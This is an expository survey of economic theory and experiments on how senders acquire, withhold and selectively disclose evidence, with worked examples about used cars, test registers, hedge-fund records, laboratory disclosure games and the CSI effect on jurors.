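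In the only equilibrium left, the sender learns nothing and has her ignorance certified. She never stays silent, because the receiver would then assume the worst.

A fee removes the sender's temptation to learn slightly more, because news is worth certifying only if it is better than *a* by more than the fee. The sender can then settle for a test that separates clearly good quality from bad.

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's uniform example, suppose the cost of learning is 0.2 times the average squared distance between 0.5 and the quality the sender comes to expect. The sender then learns something only if the certification fee is between 0.05 and 0.45. The best fee for the receiver is 0.25. At that fee, the sender learns whether quality is above or below 0.5 and certifies it if it is above. The receiver's average squared error is then 0.021, compared with 0.083 when certification is free.

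Even a tiny cost of acquiring evidence can also reduce what the buyer learns. In the earlier example, every seller had an exact report and could pay 0.2 to show it. The buyer saw the exact score of every car above 0.4, and his average squared error was 0.005. If sellers must first pay a tiny amount to learn about their cars, and finer information costs more, they find out only whether the car is above 0.4, and his error is 0.023. A seller doesn't gain on average from knowing how far above 0.4 her car is, so she won't pay to find out.

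The first car example, where showing a report was free and 40% of sellers still tested, doesn't contradict these results, because its assumptions differ. Sellers there could buy only one test, which revealed everything, and those who didn't test couldn't prove their ignorance. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the sender can shape her test and certify that she has learned nothing. They argue that their main findings also hold in a version of the Dye model.

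How much the receiver gains from evidence also depends on what he has to decide. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, studies a receiver who can only accept or reject a proposal. Suppose a bank should lend if a project is worth at least 0.6, and the average project is worth 0.5. If stronger evidence costs the entrepreneur more, he will look for evidence that puts the value at exactly 0.6. The bank then lends but gains nothing, because at 0.6 lending and refusing are equally good. Preusser shows that in such cases the receiver is typically no better off than if he had decided without evidence.

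The bank would gain if it could commit in advance to a bar above 0.6. It might even have to promise some loans to entrepreneurs with poor results, so that testing is worth the cost. When nature supplies the evidence, the receiver gains nothing from this kind of commitment, as shown by Sher and by Hart, Kremer and Perry.

### Pass/fail tests

In most of these models the sender chooses a crude test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find the same for a seller who chooses among costly tests. They extend the minimum principle from the Dye model by showing that, in equilibrium, the test and the seller's disclosure policy together minimise the value of an asset whose seller discloses nothing. Simple pass/fail certificates are therefore likely to dominate the market. The paper adds that a planner could make the market more efficient, and reduce spending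 on tests, by raising the standard for a pass.

Shishkin (2022), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, asks how a test's pass mark depends on its reliability, which is the fixed probability that it produces evidence. An entrepreneur designs the test at no cost. If it produces evidence, she can show it or pretend to have none. An investor funds her project if he expects it to be worth at least as much as his best alternative, whose value she doesn't know. The distribution of that value peaks above the average quality of projects.

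When reliability is low, the entrepreneur chooses a pass/fail test. The pass mark rises with reliability if testing is overt and falls if it is covert. Shishkin illustrates his results with uniformly distributed quality and a triangular distribution of alternatives that peaks at 0.6. For that case his model gives these pass marks:

| Reliability | Pass mark, overt test | Pass mark, covert test |
|---|---|---|
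| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With a covert test, the entrepreneur takes the investor's view of silence as given. As tests become more reliable, the investor becomes more sceptical of silence, so the entrepreneur lowers the pass mark to raise her chance of having a pass to disclose.

With an overt test, she also considers how the pass mark affects his view of silence. A lower mark leaves her fewer failures to hide, so he thinks better of silence. She therefore sets the mark lower than she would if the test were covert. But as reliability rises, the average quality of silent projects falls towards the pass mark. Projects that just fail then lower the average less, so she has less reason to keep the mark low.

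Once reliability exceeds 0.72, it no longer matters whether the investor sees the test. The entrepreneur still reports a simple pass for projects above 0.35, but she also reveals the exact quality of middling ones. At a reliability of 0.9, for example, she reveals it for those between 0.24 and 0.35 and hides anything worse.

Shishkin's entrepreneur runs an informative test even when the investor is watching, whereas Whitmeyer and Zhang's sender learns nothing. This is partly because the entrepreneur's tests are free, but more importantly because the investor would often refuse to fund a project of average quality. She therefore needs evidence that can show some projects are better than the investor's alternative, while a seller who gets the average price without a test doesn't.

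### When disclosure is compulsory

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that a law making sellers disclose what they know can hurt buyers. In its model, a seller always tests and discloses if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is compulsory.

The car example shows why. If the law forces every seller who has a score to reveal it, a silent seller must be untested, and the buyer can safely offer her 0.5. A seller who tests is offered her score, which also averages 0.5, so, as with overt testing, she gains nothing from a test and won't pay for one. The law restores the buyer's trust in silence, but only because sellers stop testing and so have no evidence to hide.

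Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, trace this to a property of Bayes' rule. Before anyone investigates, the receiver's expected later belief equals his present one. A sender who must reveal whatever she finds can't raise his belief on average, so if her payoff is proportional to that belief, she has no reason to pay for an investigation. An investigation becomes worth paying for when she can hide bad results.

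Because enforcement is imperfect, a seller who hides a report usually faces only a chance of a penalty. In the previous section, a penalty for hiding made sellers reveal more. When sellers have to buy their evidence, the penalty also makes fewer of them test. At K = 0.4, an expected penalty of 0.1 cuts the share of sellers who test from 40% to 25%. Those who do test show more of their results, but the share of all cars with a visible report falls from 22% to 16%, and the buyer's average squared error rises from 0.064 to 0.072.

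Xu and Suen show that a higher penalty for hiding evidence can lead to more hiding. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and any evidence the sender finds points the right way 90% of the time. She finds evidence with probability x if she spends 0.15x². If the expected penalty for hiding rises from 0.12 to 0.15, their formulas imply that her chance of finding evidence falls from 93% to 83%, while the chance that she hides bad evidence if she finds it doubles from 33% to 67%. The receiver sees evidence 56% of the time, down from 78%. Because he expects her to investigate less, he is more willing to attribute silence to ignorance, which makes hiding bad evidence more effective.

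Competition can have a similar effect, because a second sender with his own evidence reduces the first sender's influence on the receiver, which gives the first sender less reason to investigate. Xu and Suen find that the receiver can be better off with one biased sender than with two.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a firm that risks a fine if it hides what it knows about its product. They find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes the firm search less for information.

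Whether less testing is a loss depends on what the information is for. In the car example, the information only changes who gets which price, so every test wastes money from society's point of view. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this kind of information from information that makes the thing being sold more valuable. He concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to acquire too much information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

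Suppose a test also tells the buyer which part to replace, which makes a car worth 0.1 more on average. Under compulsory disclosure, tested cars sell for 0.6 on average and untested ones for 0.5. A seller therefore tests exactly when the test costs less than 0.1, which is also when it adds more value than it costs. Compulsory disclosure removes only the extra incentive to test that comes from being able to hide a bad score.

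Buyers are in a different position. If disclosure were mandatory, a buyer who surveyed land and found oil would have to tell the owner, who would then raise the price, so the buyer would gain little from paying for the survey. Shavell concludes that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent if they are to look for useful information.

His conclusion about sellers has limits too. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that compulsory disclosure is no longer best if owners know more than buyers before investigating, as many do. Pavan and Tirole point out that a party that learns something after signing a contract may be unable to prove that it didn't know earlier, so a duty to disclose before signing can deter it from revealing what it learns later. They find that compulsory disclosure is always best if the parties come by their information without trying, but only under strong conditions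 if they have to look for it. Well-designed penalties generally do better than a simple duty.

### When testing is compulsory

The law could require sellers to test instead of punishing those who hide results. In the car example, the buyer would then know that every seller has a score, so sellers would disclose their scores even without a duty to do so. The buyer would learn every score, but at K = 0.4 the tests would cost sellers 0.2 on average.

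The law could also make a seller who shows no report liable for damages, whether she hid one or never had the car tested. Unlike a penalty for hiding, this makes not testing more expensive too. The table compares the rules at K = 0.4, with each expected penalty set at 0.1. Where a rule has more than one stable equilibrium, the table shows the one with less testing.

| Rule | Sellers who test | Cars with a visible report | Buyer's offer after silence |
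|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 40% | 22% | 0.44 |
| Penalty for hiding a report | 25% | 16% | 0.46 |
| Fully enforced duty to disclose | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Penalty for showing no report | 66% | 48% | 0.37 |
| Compulsory testing | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A penalty on all silent sellers encourages testing, while a penalty of the same size on only those who hide something discourages it. Golding was referring to the second kind when he warned that a liability rule could discourage firms from finding out about their own products. Penalising all silent sellers gets the buyer more evidence and makes him more sceptical, but it also punishes sellers for whom a test costs more than it is worth.

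Compulsory testing has a better justification if it changes what sellers make. In Golding's model, a firm that can't prove its quality has too little reason to improve it. In his example, a better manufacturing process would raise average quality by 0.25 and cost only 0.016. A test costs 0.203 and is inconclusive one time in four. Without a testing law, no firm improves or tests its product, because doing both would leave it 0.031 worse off. If every firm must test, improving the product becomes worthwhile, and society gains 0.031 after paying for the tests. But if a test cost 0.25, the same law would leave society 0.016 worse off.

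Another problem for an authority that asks for tests only when it wants them is that a sender may run extra tests unasked and report only the good ones. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) shows that a testing policy allows this if it doesn't depend on earlier results. The best policies make later requests or decisions depend on what earlier tests found, even if those findings no longer matter in themselves.

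## Showing some pieces of evidence and withholding others

A seller may run extra tests and report only the good results. The buyer then has to infer from those results how many others exist and what they are. The Dye model does not cover this case, because its sender shows either all of her evidence or none of it.

Which pieces of evidence a sender can withhold depends on how the pieces are related. Under what Rappoport calls independent collection, she can show any subset of them, as an entrepreneur can with customer reviews. Under sequential collection, each piece builds on the one before, so she can show a piece only if she also shows all the earlier ones. For example, a prosecutor who reveals what investigators learned about a suspect's alibi also reveals that they had found a suspect.

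Suppose a manufacturer's product passes two safety tests, fails the third and passes the fourth. Under independent collection, the manufacturer can show the three passes and hide the failure. Under sequential collection, it can't show the last pass without also showing the failure, so in effect it chooses between showing the first two passes and showing all four results.

### Showing successes and hiding failures

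*Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) studies independent collection in a market where a company's manager wants a high share price. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) sets out the same model in a simple form. The company has several projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. By the time the manager reports, he has learned each project's outcome with probability θ. He can prove any outcome he knows, but can't prove that he doesn't know an outcome.

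Full disclosure is not an equilibrium here. If investors believed that the manager disclosed everything, they would treat any project he left out as undecided. He would then leave out the failures. Shin concentrates on the equilibrium in which the manager shows every success and no failure, and calls this the sanitization strategy. (More complicated equilibria exist too.)

Investors who expect this strategy can work out what an unmentioned project is worth. The chance that a project will succeed but the manager doesn't know it yet is r(1 − θ). The chance that he shows nothing about it is 1 − θr. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that an unmentioned project will succeed:

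q = (r − θr) / (1 − θr)

Suppose r is one-half and a company with five projects shows two successes. If the manager knows half of all outcomes, each of the other three projects has a one-in-three chance of success, so investors expect one more success in total. If he knows 90% of outcomes, each has a 9% chance, and investors expect 0.27 more successes. Under Rappoport's definition, investors expect more evidence when θ is higher, because a higher θ makes any set of known outcomes more likely relative to any smaller set that the manager could show instead.

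Shin's model also predicts that returns vary more after a poor report than after a good one, because a poor report leaves investors unsure about more projects. If a company with five projects shows only one success, investors don't know how the other four turned out.

### Three passes

In Shin's model investors know how many projects there are, but a buyer who sees test results often doesn't know how many tests were run. Suppose he thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe product passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. The manufacturer shows him three passes.

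Suppose a seller shows a buyer three passed tests and would hide any failure. A safe product passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, and the buyer initially thinks the two are equally likely. If he knows that the seller ran exactly three tests, the probability of three passes is 0.9³, or 0.729, for a safe product and 0.5³, or 0.125, for an unsafe one. He is therefore 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or 85%, sure that the product is safe. If he knows that the seller ran four, it must be hiding a failure, which could be any one of the four results. A safe product produces three passes and a failure with probability 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or 0.292, and an unsafe one with probability 4 × 0.5⁴, or 0.25, so his belief that the product is safe falls to 54%. If he is unsure whether the seller ran three or four, he weights the probability for each number of tests by how likely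 he thinks that number is, then adds the results separately for safe and unsafe products before comparing them.

| What the buyer believes about the number of tests | Belief that the product is safe, if the manufacturer can show any results | The same, if it can show only an initial run |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly three | 85% | 85% |
| Three or four, equally likely | 73% | 81% |
| Four is three times as likely as three | 65% | 75% |
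| Certainly four | 54% | 54% |

The buyer sees the same three passes in every row. In the middle rows, he trusts them more under sequential collection than under independent collection, because a hidden failure can only have come last. Under independent collection, the failure could have come at any point, so an unsafe product has more ways to produce three passes.

Going down the table, four tests become more likely relative to three, which is the kind of shift Rappoport's theorem requires. Any rise in the chance of the larger number meets this requirement when only two numbers are possible, but a higher average isn't enough when there are more than two, as the earlier example of a sender with 0, 1 or 2 pieces of evidence showed. In that case, a higher average number of tests can make the buyer trust silence more and a single pass less.

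Suppose the buyer first thinks there is a 30% chance that the manufacturer ran no test and a 70% chance that it ran one. If the manufacturer shows him no results, he is 36% sure that the product is safe. He then revises the chances of zero, one and two tests to 30%, 20% and 50%. The average number of tests rises from 0.7 to 1.2, but his belief after silence also rises, to 38%. A second test gives an unsafe product a second chance to pass, so fewer manufacturers have only failures to hide. But he becomes more suspicious of a single pass, which now makes him 44% sure that the product is safe, down from 64%.

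### When senders hide passes or show failures

Under the sanitization strategy, whether the sender shows a piece of evidence doesn't depend on what else the sender has. Rappoport points out that this independence doesn't hold in general, and that the strategy relies on mild assumptions about how the evidence is distributed.

It fails, for example, if the buyer knows that the manufacturer ran either three tests or ten, with equal probability. Showing a fourth pass would prove that there were ten, and a product that passes only four tests in ten is almost certainly unsafe. A manufacturer with four passes out of ten therefore does better to hide one of them along with the six failures. In the receiver-optimal equilibrium, every manufacturer with between three and seven passes out of ten shows exactly three, and the buyer is 44% sure that the product is safe. A manufacturer with eight passes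 shows all eight, and the buyer is 82% sure.

Senders may also show unfavourable evidence. In *Strategic argumentation*, Dziuda (2011) studies an expert who has arguments for and against an option and can show any of them. The expert is either honest and shows all his arguments, or biased towards the option. In every equilibrium, the biased expert shows some arguments against it.

A one-sided report looks dishonest. In the testing example, suppose the number of tests is equally likely to be anything from three to ten, and one manufacturer in ten is honest. If all the others hid every failure, the buyer would be 40% sure of a product with three passes and nothing else, since the manufacturer might have hidden many failures. But he would be 54% sure of one with three passes and one failure, because only an honest manufacturer would show a failure. A dishonest manufacturer with several failures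 would therefore show one of them.

In equilibrium, dishonest manufacturers show a single failure just often enough that it has no effect on the buyer, who is 40% sure that the product is safe whether or not he sees a failure. Dziuda finds the same, and explains that an unfavourable argument is bad news about the option but also makes it less likely that the expert is hiding others, and that these two effects cancel out. A manufacturer that shows two failures with its three passes must be honest, and the buyer is then only 19% sure that the product is safe.

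This depends on the buyer fearing that many failures are hidden. If he knew there were only three or four tests, he would be 74% sure if the manufacturer hid its one failure and 54% sure if it admitted the failure.

Dziuda (2006), an earlier draft of *Strategic Argumentation*, gives the example of an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that disclosed that the program cost more than its competitors and handled errors worse. Dziuda also considers an expert who might be biased in either direction. A long report favouring one option reveals which way he might lean, so the receiver knows which arguments may be missing, but the receiver ignores a short report, which doesn't reveal his possible bias.

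### What a register of tests changes

If a manufacturer has to enter each test in a public register before it knows the result, the buyer knows how many tests it ran. After seeing three passes, he is 85% sure if the register lists three tests and 54% sure if it lists four. Without the register, if he thought three and four tests equally likely, he would be 73% sure in both cases, so the register helps a manufacturer that ran three tests and hurts one that ran four.

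The register only needs to list the tests, not their results. Once the buyer knows that a fourth result exists, he assumes that the manufacturer would have shown a pass, so hiding the result reveals a failure. This unravelling argument works here because the register satisfies its last assumption, that the receiver knows the sender has the evidence. The manufacturer has to register each test before it learns the result. Otherwise it could register only the tests that its product passed.

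The buyer learns less from a register if tests can fail to produce a result for innocent reasons. Suppose one test in five produces no usable result, whether or not the product is safe. The register lists four tests and the manufacturer shows three passes. The fourth test may have been a failure or may have produced no usable result, and the buyer is 73% sure that the product is safe. This happens to match his belief when there is no register, every test works, and he thinks the manufacturer is equally likely to have run three or four tests. If the manufacturer can also run tests without registering them, the buyer learns only the minimum number of tests from the register.

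In Dziuda's draft, the receiver does better when she has a more precise idea of how many arguments exist, as an experienced investor has when she talks to a financial adviser. She may even prefer an adviser who knows less if he is likely to be biased. His arguments are a poorer guide to the truth, but she can estimate more accurately how many he has and therefore how many he is hiding.

A register also makes testing overt. As the car example showed, sellers who have to pay for tests may then stop testing, so a register can give the buyer fewer results, even though they are easier to interpret.

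### Records with no known length

Sometimes no register exists and the receiver can't put an upper limit on how much evidence the sender has. Jiang, in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money for a while before approaching outside investors. The investors don't know when the fund began trading, so the manager can leave out a bad early period by picking a later starting date. He must show every return after that date, so he can't leave out a bad week in the middle. Rappoport notes that job applicants can similarly choose where their employment history starts but can't hide later gaps.

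In Jiang's model the fund is either a success or a failure, and each week's return is either high or low. A return matches the fund's true quality with probability p/(p + q), where p is greater than q. After each week the record continues with probability p + q, so it can be any length, and there may be more returns no matter how many the manager shows.

Let M be the largest lead of high weeks over low weeks that he can get by choosing the starting date. If he does best by showing nothing, M is zero. In equilibrium, every manager with the same M gets the same response from investors. If they start by thinking success and failure equally likely, they end up with these odds of failure against success:

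(q/p)^M × (q/p) × (p − α)/(q − α), where α = [1 − √(1 − 4pq)] / 2

The first factor, (q/p)^M, gives the odds if investors take the record at face value. The rest, the penalty for what may be missing, doesn't depend on M but grows with the length of record investors expect. The next table assumes that a successful fund has high returns in three weeks out of four and a failing fund in one week out of four.

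| Average length of a record | Penalty (multiplies the odds of failure) | Belief in success, lead of 0 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record taken at face value | 1 | 50% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 1 week | 1.4 | 41% | 86% | 99% |
| 9 weeks | 4.3 | 19% | 68% | 98% |
| 99 weeks | 34 | 3% | 21% | 88% |
| 999 weeks | 334 | 0.3% | 3% | 42% |

Given enough weeks, even a failing fund will probably have a short run of good returns, though it can only use a run that gives it a lead by the final week. A lead of two therefore means less when the record could be long. Jiang proves that longer expected records always lower investors' belief, and that this belief approaches zero as the expected length grows without limit. Rappoport's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a finite number of types, but the results agree. When investors expect longer records and the returns are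 as informative as before, each record becomes more likely relative to any shorter one the manager could cut it down to.

More informative returns always hurt a manager who can't show a lead, because they make investors more confident that he has something bad to hide. They help a manager whose lead is large enough.

Jiang's managers, like Dziuda's experts, sometimes show bad evidence they could have hidden, even though none of the managers is honest by nature. When records last nine weeks on average, investors who are shown nothing are 19% sure that the fund is a success. A fund whose whole record is one low week has a 25% chance of being a success. If only such funds showed a single low week, investors who saw one would be 25% sure, so managers with worse records would cut those records down to the last low week to get the same response. Enough of them do this that investors who see a single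 low week are also 19% sure.

### Why early disclosure can backfire

What a sender shows also affects how much more evidence the receiver expects. Shin (2006) uses this to explain why share prices seem to drift upwards for months after good earnings news. If investors don't know how much the manager knows, a good report suggests that he knows a lot, so they expect his later reports to reveal more and move the share price more. They want a higher return in the meantime for bearing that risk.

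The same inference makes investors more sceptical about whatever the manager leaves out. Suppose the manager of the company with five projects has either a 50% or a 90% chance of knowing each project's outcome, and investors consider the two equally likely. If he shows no successes, investors put the chance that he is well informed at 17%, and each project's chance of success at 29%. If he shows three, the chance that he is well informed rises to 76%, and each of the other two projects has only a 15% chance of success. He still gains from showing the three successes, but by less than if investors had learned nothing about how much he knows.

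When evidence arrives over time, a sender may therefore want to wait. Rappoport considers an entrepreneur who first tries to build a prototype and then may test its performance. An investor can meet her both early on and just before he invests. She cares only about how much he invests, and he cares only about what evidence she has at the end. Nothing she shows him is dated.

Suppose an entrepreneur is worth 0 to him with nothing, 10 with an untested prototype, and 2 with a prototype that has failed its test. At the early meeting, half of all entrepreneurs have nothing, a quarter have an untested prototype, and a quarter have a failed one. By the final meeting, half of those untested prototypes have failed. Of the entrepreneurs who had nothing, a third still have nothing, a third have an untested prototype, and a third have a failed one.

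If everyone with a prototype showed it early, three-quarters of those prototypes would have failed by the end. The investor would pay 4 for one that came without a test result. A prototype that appeared only at the final meeting would have failed half the time, and he would pay 6 for it, so entrepreneurs would prefer to wait. If they all do, he pays 4.8 for any prototype, the same as if he had never held the early meeting. Showing the prototype early proves that the entrepreneur had plenty of time to test it, which makes the missing test result look worse.

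Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz found a related pattern in a market where a manager may receive two pieces of news. Investors read a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one, even though when the manager gets his news is unrelated to the company's value. Managers in the model want a high share price at both dates, so some disclose early anyway.

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) add public news about the market to a model where the company has at most one piece of evidence. Bad news lowers the price of a silent company and can trigger immediate disclosure, while good news delays disclosure. This may explain why companies' bad announcements tend to cluster in bad times. Both papers rely on special cases of Rappoport's theorem. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer use Jung and Kwon's result that a silent sender earns more when it seems less likely to have evidence, so a company has a reason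 to avoid early moves that make it look well informed.

### When an early inspection cannot help

Rappoport gives an exact condition for when the receiver has no reason to hold an early meeting. The condition, which he calls the unique evidence path property, requires that if a type can pass for two others, one of those two can pass for the other. Each type's possible disclosures then form a single sequence, from no evidence to all the evidence it has.

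Sequential collection satisfies the condition. An entrepreneur with a prototype and a test result can pass for one with only a prototype or one with nothing, and an entrepreneur with only a prototype can pass for one with nothing. The Dye model also satisfies it. Independent collection doesn't, because a prosecutor with DNA evidence and a witness can pass for one with only the DNA evidence or one with only the witness, and neither of those two prosecutors can pass for the other.

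If the condition holds, the receiver never gains from an early meeting, whatever his preferences and beliefs. On a single line, senders differ only in how far they have got, and early disclosure suggests that a sender will get further by the end. By Theorem 1, that makes the receiver less generous. If the condition fails, he does gain under some preferences and beliefs.

Suppose an entrepreneur may have a successful customer trial, a failed safety check, both or neither, and either can come first. She is worth 10 to the investor with only the trial, 2 with both, 0 with only the failed check and 3 with neither. At the early meeting, a third of entrepreneurs have only the trial, a third have only the failed check, and a third have neither. By the end, half of those who started with one piece of evidence also have the other, and those who started with neither are equally likely to have each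 of the four combinations.

Here an entrepreneur who has the trial early wants to show it, because doing so proves that she began with good news. By the end there is an even chance that she is hiding a failed check, and the investor pays her 6. If an entrepreneur first shows a trial at the final meeting, that chance is three in four, because many of those who were silent early on already had a failed check. The investor pays her 4. With only a final meeting, the investor would pay both groups 5, underpaying the first and overpaying the second.

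## How people read missing evidence in experiments and markets

In all the models so far, the receiver draws the correct inference from missing evidence. Economists have tested this in laboratories since the 1980s and have usually found that people are sceptical, but less so than the models predict. Few of the experiments vary how much evidence the receiver expects, so most test only scepticism in general and not Rappoport's ordering.

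### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a simple game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is closer to the truth. In theory, only a sender with a 1 has no reason to report.

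In practice, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. When Jin and colleagues asked players what they expected each other to do, senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Suppose senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and receivers guess 2.5 when they see nothing. The right guess would be 1.5, but as long as receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent.

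The receivers in this game always knew the sender had a number, so the results can't show whether people become more sceptical when they expect more evidence.

People may also be less sceptical when they dislike the conclusion that scepticism leads to. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) varied whether the hidden fact was neutral or reflected on the receiver personally, and whether the sceptical conclusion was one the receiver would like to believe. Compared with the neutral game, receivers were much less sceptical when that conclusion threatened their view of themselves, but no more sceptical when it flattered them.

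Hagenbach and Saucet suggest two explanations. Receivers may draw the sceptical conclusion and then persuade themselves not to believe it, or they may reason in steps and stop early when they dislike the conclusion they are approaching. In the car example, where every seller has a report, a buyer who stops after one step offers a silent seller 0.25 for a car that is worth nothing.

### How trusting buyers change what sellers show

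The car example also shows how trusting buyers affect sellers. Suppose some buyers ignore the absence of a report and offer every silent seller 0.5. The others are sophisticated and offer what silent sellers' cars are worth on average. A seller doesn't know which kind of buyer she will meet, so she hides her report if its score is below the average offer to silent sellers.

| Share of buyers who are trusting | Average offer after silence if half of sellers have a report | If nine in ten have one | If all have one |
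|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0 |
| One in five | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Half | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even a few trusting buyers prevent full unravelling. If every seller has a report and one buyer in five is trusting, sellers with scores below 0.17 stay silent. If half of buyers are trusting, a third of sellers stay silent, and their cars are worth 0.17 on average. Trusting buyers offer these sellers three times that average. Sophisticated buyers offer the average value, but they can no longer tell the silent sellers' cars apart.

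Trusting buyers also weaken the effect of expecting more evidence. When the share of sellers with reports rises from half to nine in ten, the average offer to sellers who show no report falls by 0.17 if all buyers are sophisticated, but by only 0.08 if half are trusting.

When some buyers are trusting, sellers who have to pay for tests also have less reason to buy them. In the earlier example with test costs of up to 0.4, 40% of sellers tested in one equilibrium and all tested in another. If half of buyers are trusting, 35% of sellers test, and the equilibrium in which everyone tests disappears. A test is then worth at most 0.22 to a seller, even if buyers expect every seller to have one, because trusting buyers still pay well when a seller discloses nothing.

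### More evidence to choose from

A receiver who sees only one of several pieces of evidence has to consider why the sender chose it. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, gave each sender two hidden numbers from 1 to 9. In one version, a sender was "good" if the numbers added up to at least 11. Every sender wanted to be accepted, and receivers wanted to accept only good ones. The sender made a claim about both numbers and then revealed one of them.

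Senders almost always revealed the higher number. Suppose a receiver sees a 6. If he thinks the other number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9, he puts the chance that the sender is good at 56%. If he realises that the other number is no higher than 6, the chance is only 27%. Receivers still earned significantly more with evidence than when senders could only make claims. But they did no better when they chose which number to check than when the sender chose.

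Burdea and colleagues also describe an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang (2018) in which receivers didn't know how much evidence senders had. Receivers were less sceptical when they could choose among four competing senders than when they faced only one, perhaps because choosing a sender gives people an illusion of control.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of Rappoport's ordering. In the experiment, an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow and contains balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds. In the yellow urn, 10% are As and 45% are Ds. The sender sees the urn's colour, draws some balls and shows the receiver some of them. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more the higher this guess is, and the receiver is paid for accuracy.

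Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Some senders drew one, 10 or 50 balls and could show at most one. Others drew three, 10 or 50 and could show up to three. Receivers knew both the number drawn and the limit on how many could be shown. Each student played 30 rounds in one role, and the main analysis uses the last 15.

Suppose a receiver sees a single A. If the sender drew one ball, the urn is 82% likely to be red. A sender with ten balls almost always has an A if the urn is red, but also has one 65% of the time if it is yellow, so the chance of red falls to 60%. With 50 balls, nearly every sender has an A, and the chance of red is 50%. After seeing an A, receivers guessed on average that the chance of red was 82% with one ball and 64% with 50, so they became more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from.

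The next table covers all messages. Farina and colleagues scored each message from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, treating missing balls as Ds, to compare messages of similar quality. The last column shows how far guesses should have fallen, given what senders actually did.

| Balls the sender could show | Change in balls drawn | Fall in receivers' guesses (percentage points) | Fall that would have been right |
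|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1 to 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 | From 1 to 50 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | From 3 to 10 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | From 3 to 50 | 28 | 43 |

The guesses fell by 64% to 80% of the right amount. Farina and colleagues explain this with a mix of sophisticated receivers and naive ones, who take evidence at face value and infer nothing from silence. The trusting buyers in the car example weakened the response in the same way.

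When senders could show only one ball, receivers' guesses fell no further as the number drawn rose from 10 to 50. Given how senders behaved, a further fall would have been a mistake. A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow, although this earned them less. They made up 17% of senders who drew 50 balls and could show three. Because of them, a good ball was more informative than the theory predicts.

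Receivers overestimated senders by about as much when they saw selected balls as when they saw nothing. Their guesses were about 10 points too high when the sender drew one ball and hid it, and 10 to 12 points too high when the sender chose one ball to show from 10 or 50. But selection caused more error overall because it was much more common than hiding. Senders with one ball hid it about a third of the time, while those with 10 or 50 nearly always showed as many as they could. Requiring senders to show as many as they could would therefore have changed little for those with many balls, and simulations suggest that it would have helped receivers only slightly, if at all, when the sender had just one.

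Receivers were still too optimistic in the second half of the session, even though after every round they saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had drawn. In Jin and colleagues' game, receivers only had to learn from feedback that silence means a low number, whereas here they had to learn how much to discount each combination of letters.

This experiment supports the intuition behind Rappoport's theorem but doesn't test the theorem exactly. In his model, every sender can show everything she has, whereas a sender with 50 balls in the experiment could show at most three. The receivers also knew how many balls the sender had drawn, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when they are more confident, but not certain, that evidence exists.

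*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports contrary evidence from an experiment. When the number of attributes a sender could disclose rose from one to two, senders revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to think worse of any attribute they left out, especially if they disclosed only one of the two. But receivers didn't become more sceptical, because they failed to see that a sender's decisions about the two attributes were connected. The senders' mistaken expectation still helped receivers by leading senders to disclose more. Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had, which may have made selection easier to notice.

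### Jurors who expect forensic evidence

In Rappoport's model, the prosecutor should do worse with jurors who expect more evidence. Many American prosecutors believe this happens in practice and call it the CSI effect, after a television series about crime-scene investigators. They complain that viewers acquit guilty defendants when there is no forensic evidence. In a 2005 survey by the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, 38% of prosecutors said they had lost a trial or had a hung jury for this reason. But they were guessing at jurors' reasons, and may have been inclined to blame television for their losses.

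Shelton, Kim and Barak (2006) surveyed about 1,000 people called for jury service in Ann Arbor, Michigan, before any of them had heard a case. Of these, 46% expected scientific evidence in every criminal case, and 22% expected DNA evidence in every one. *CSI* viewers expected more evidence of most kinds, but were not consistently more likely to insist on scientific evidence before convicting. In *An Indirect-Effects Model of Mediated Adjudication*, Shelton, Kim and Barak (2009) added a survey of jurors in Detroit. They argue for a broader "tech effect", in which people expect more forensic evidence because they know how far technology has advanced.

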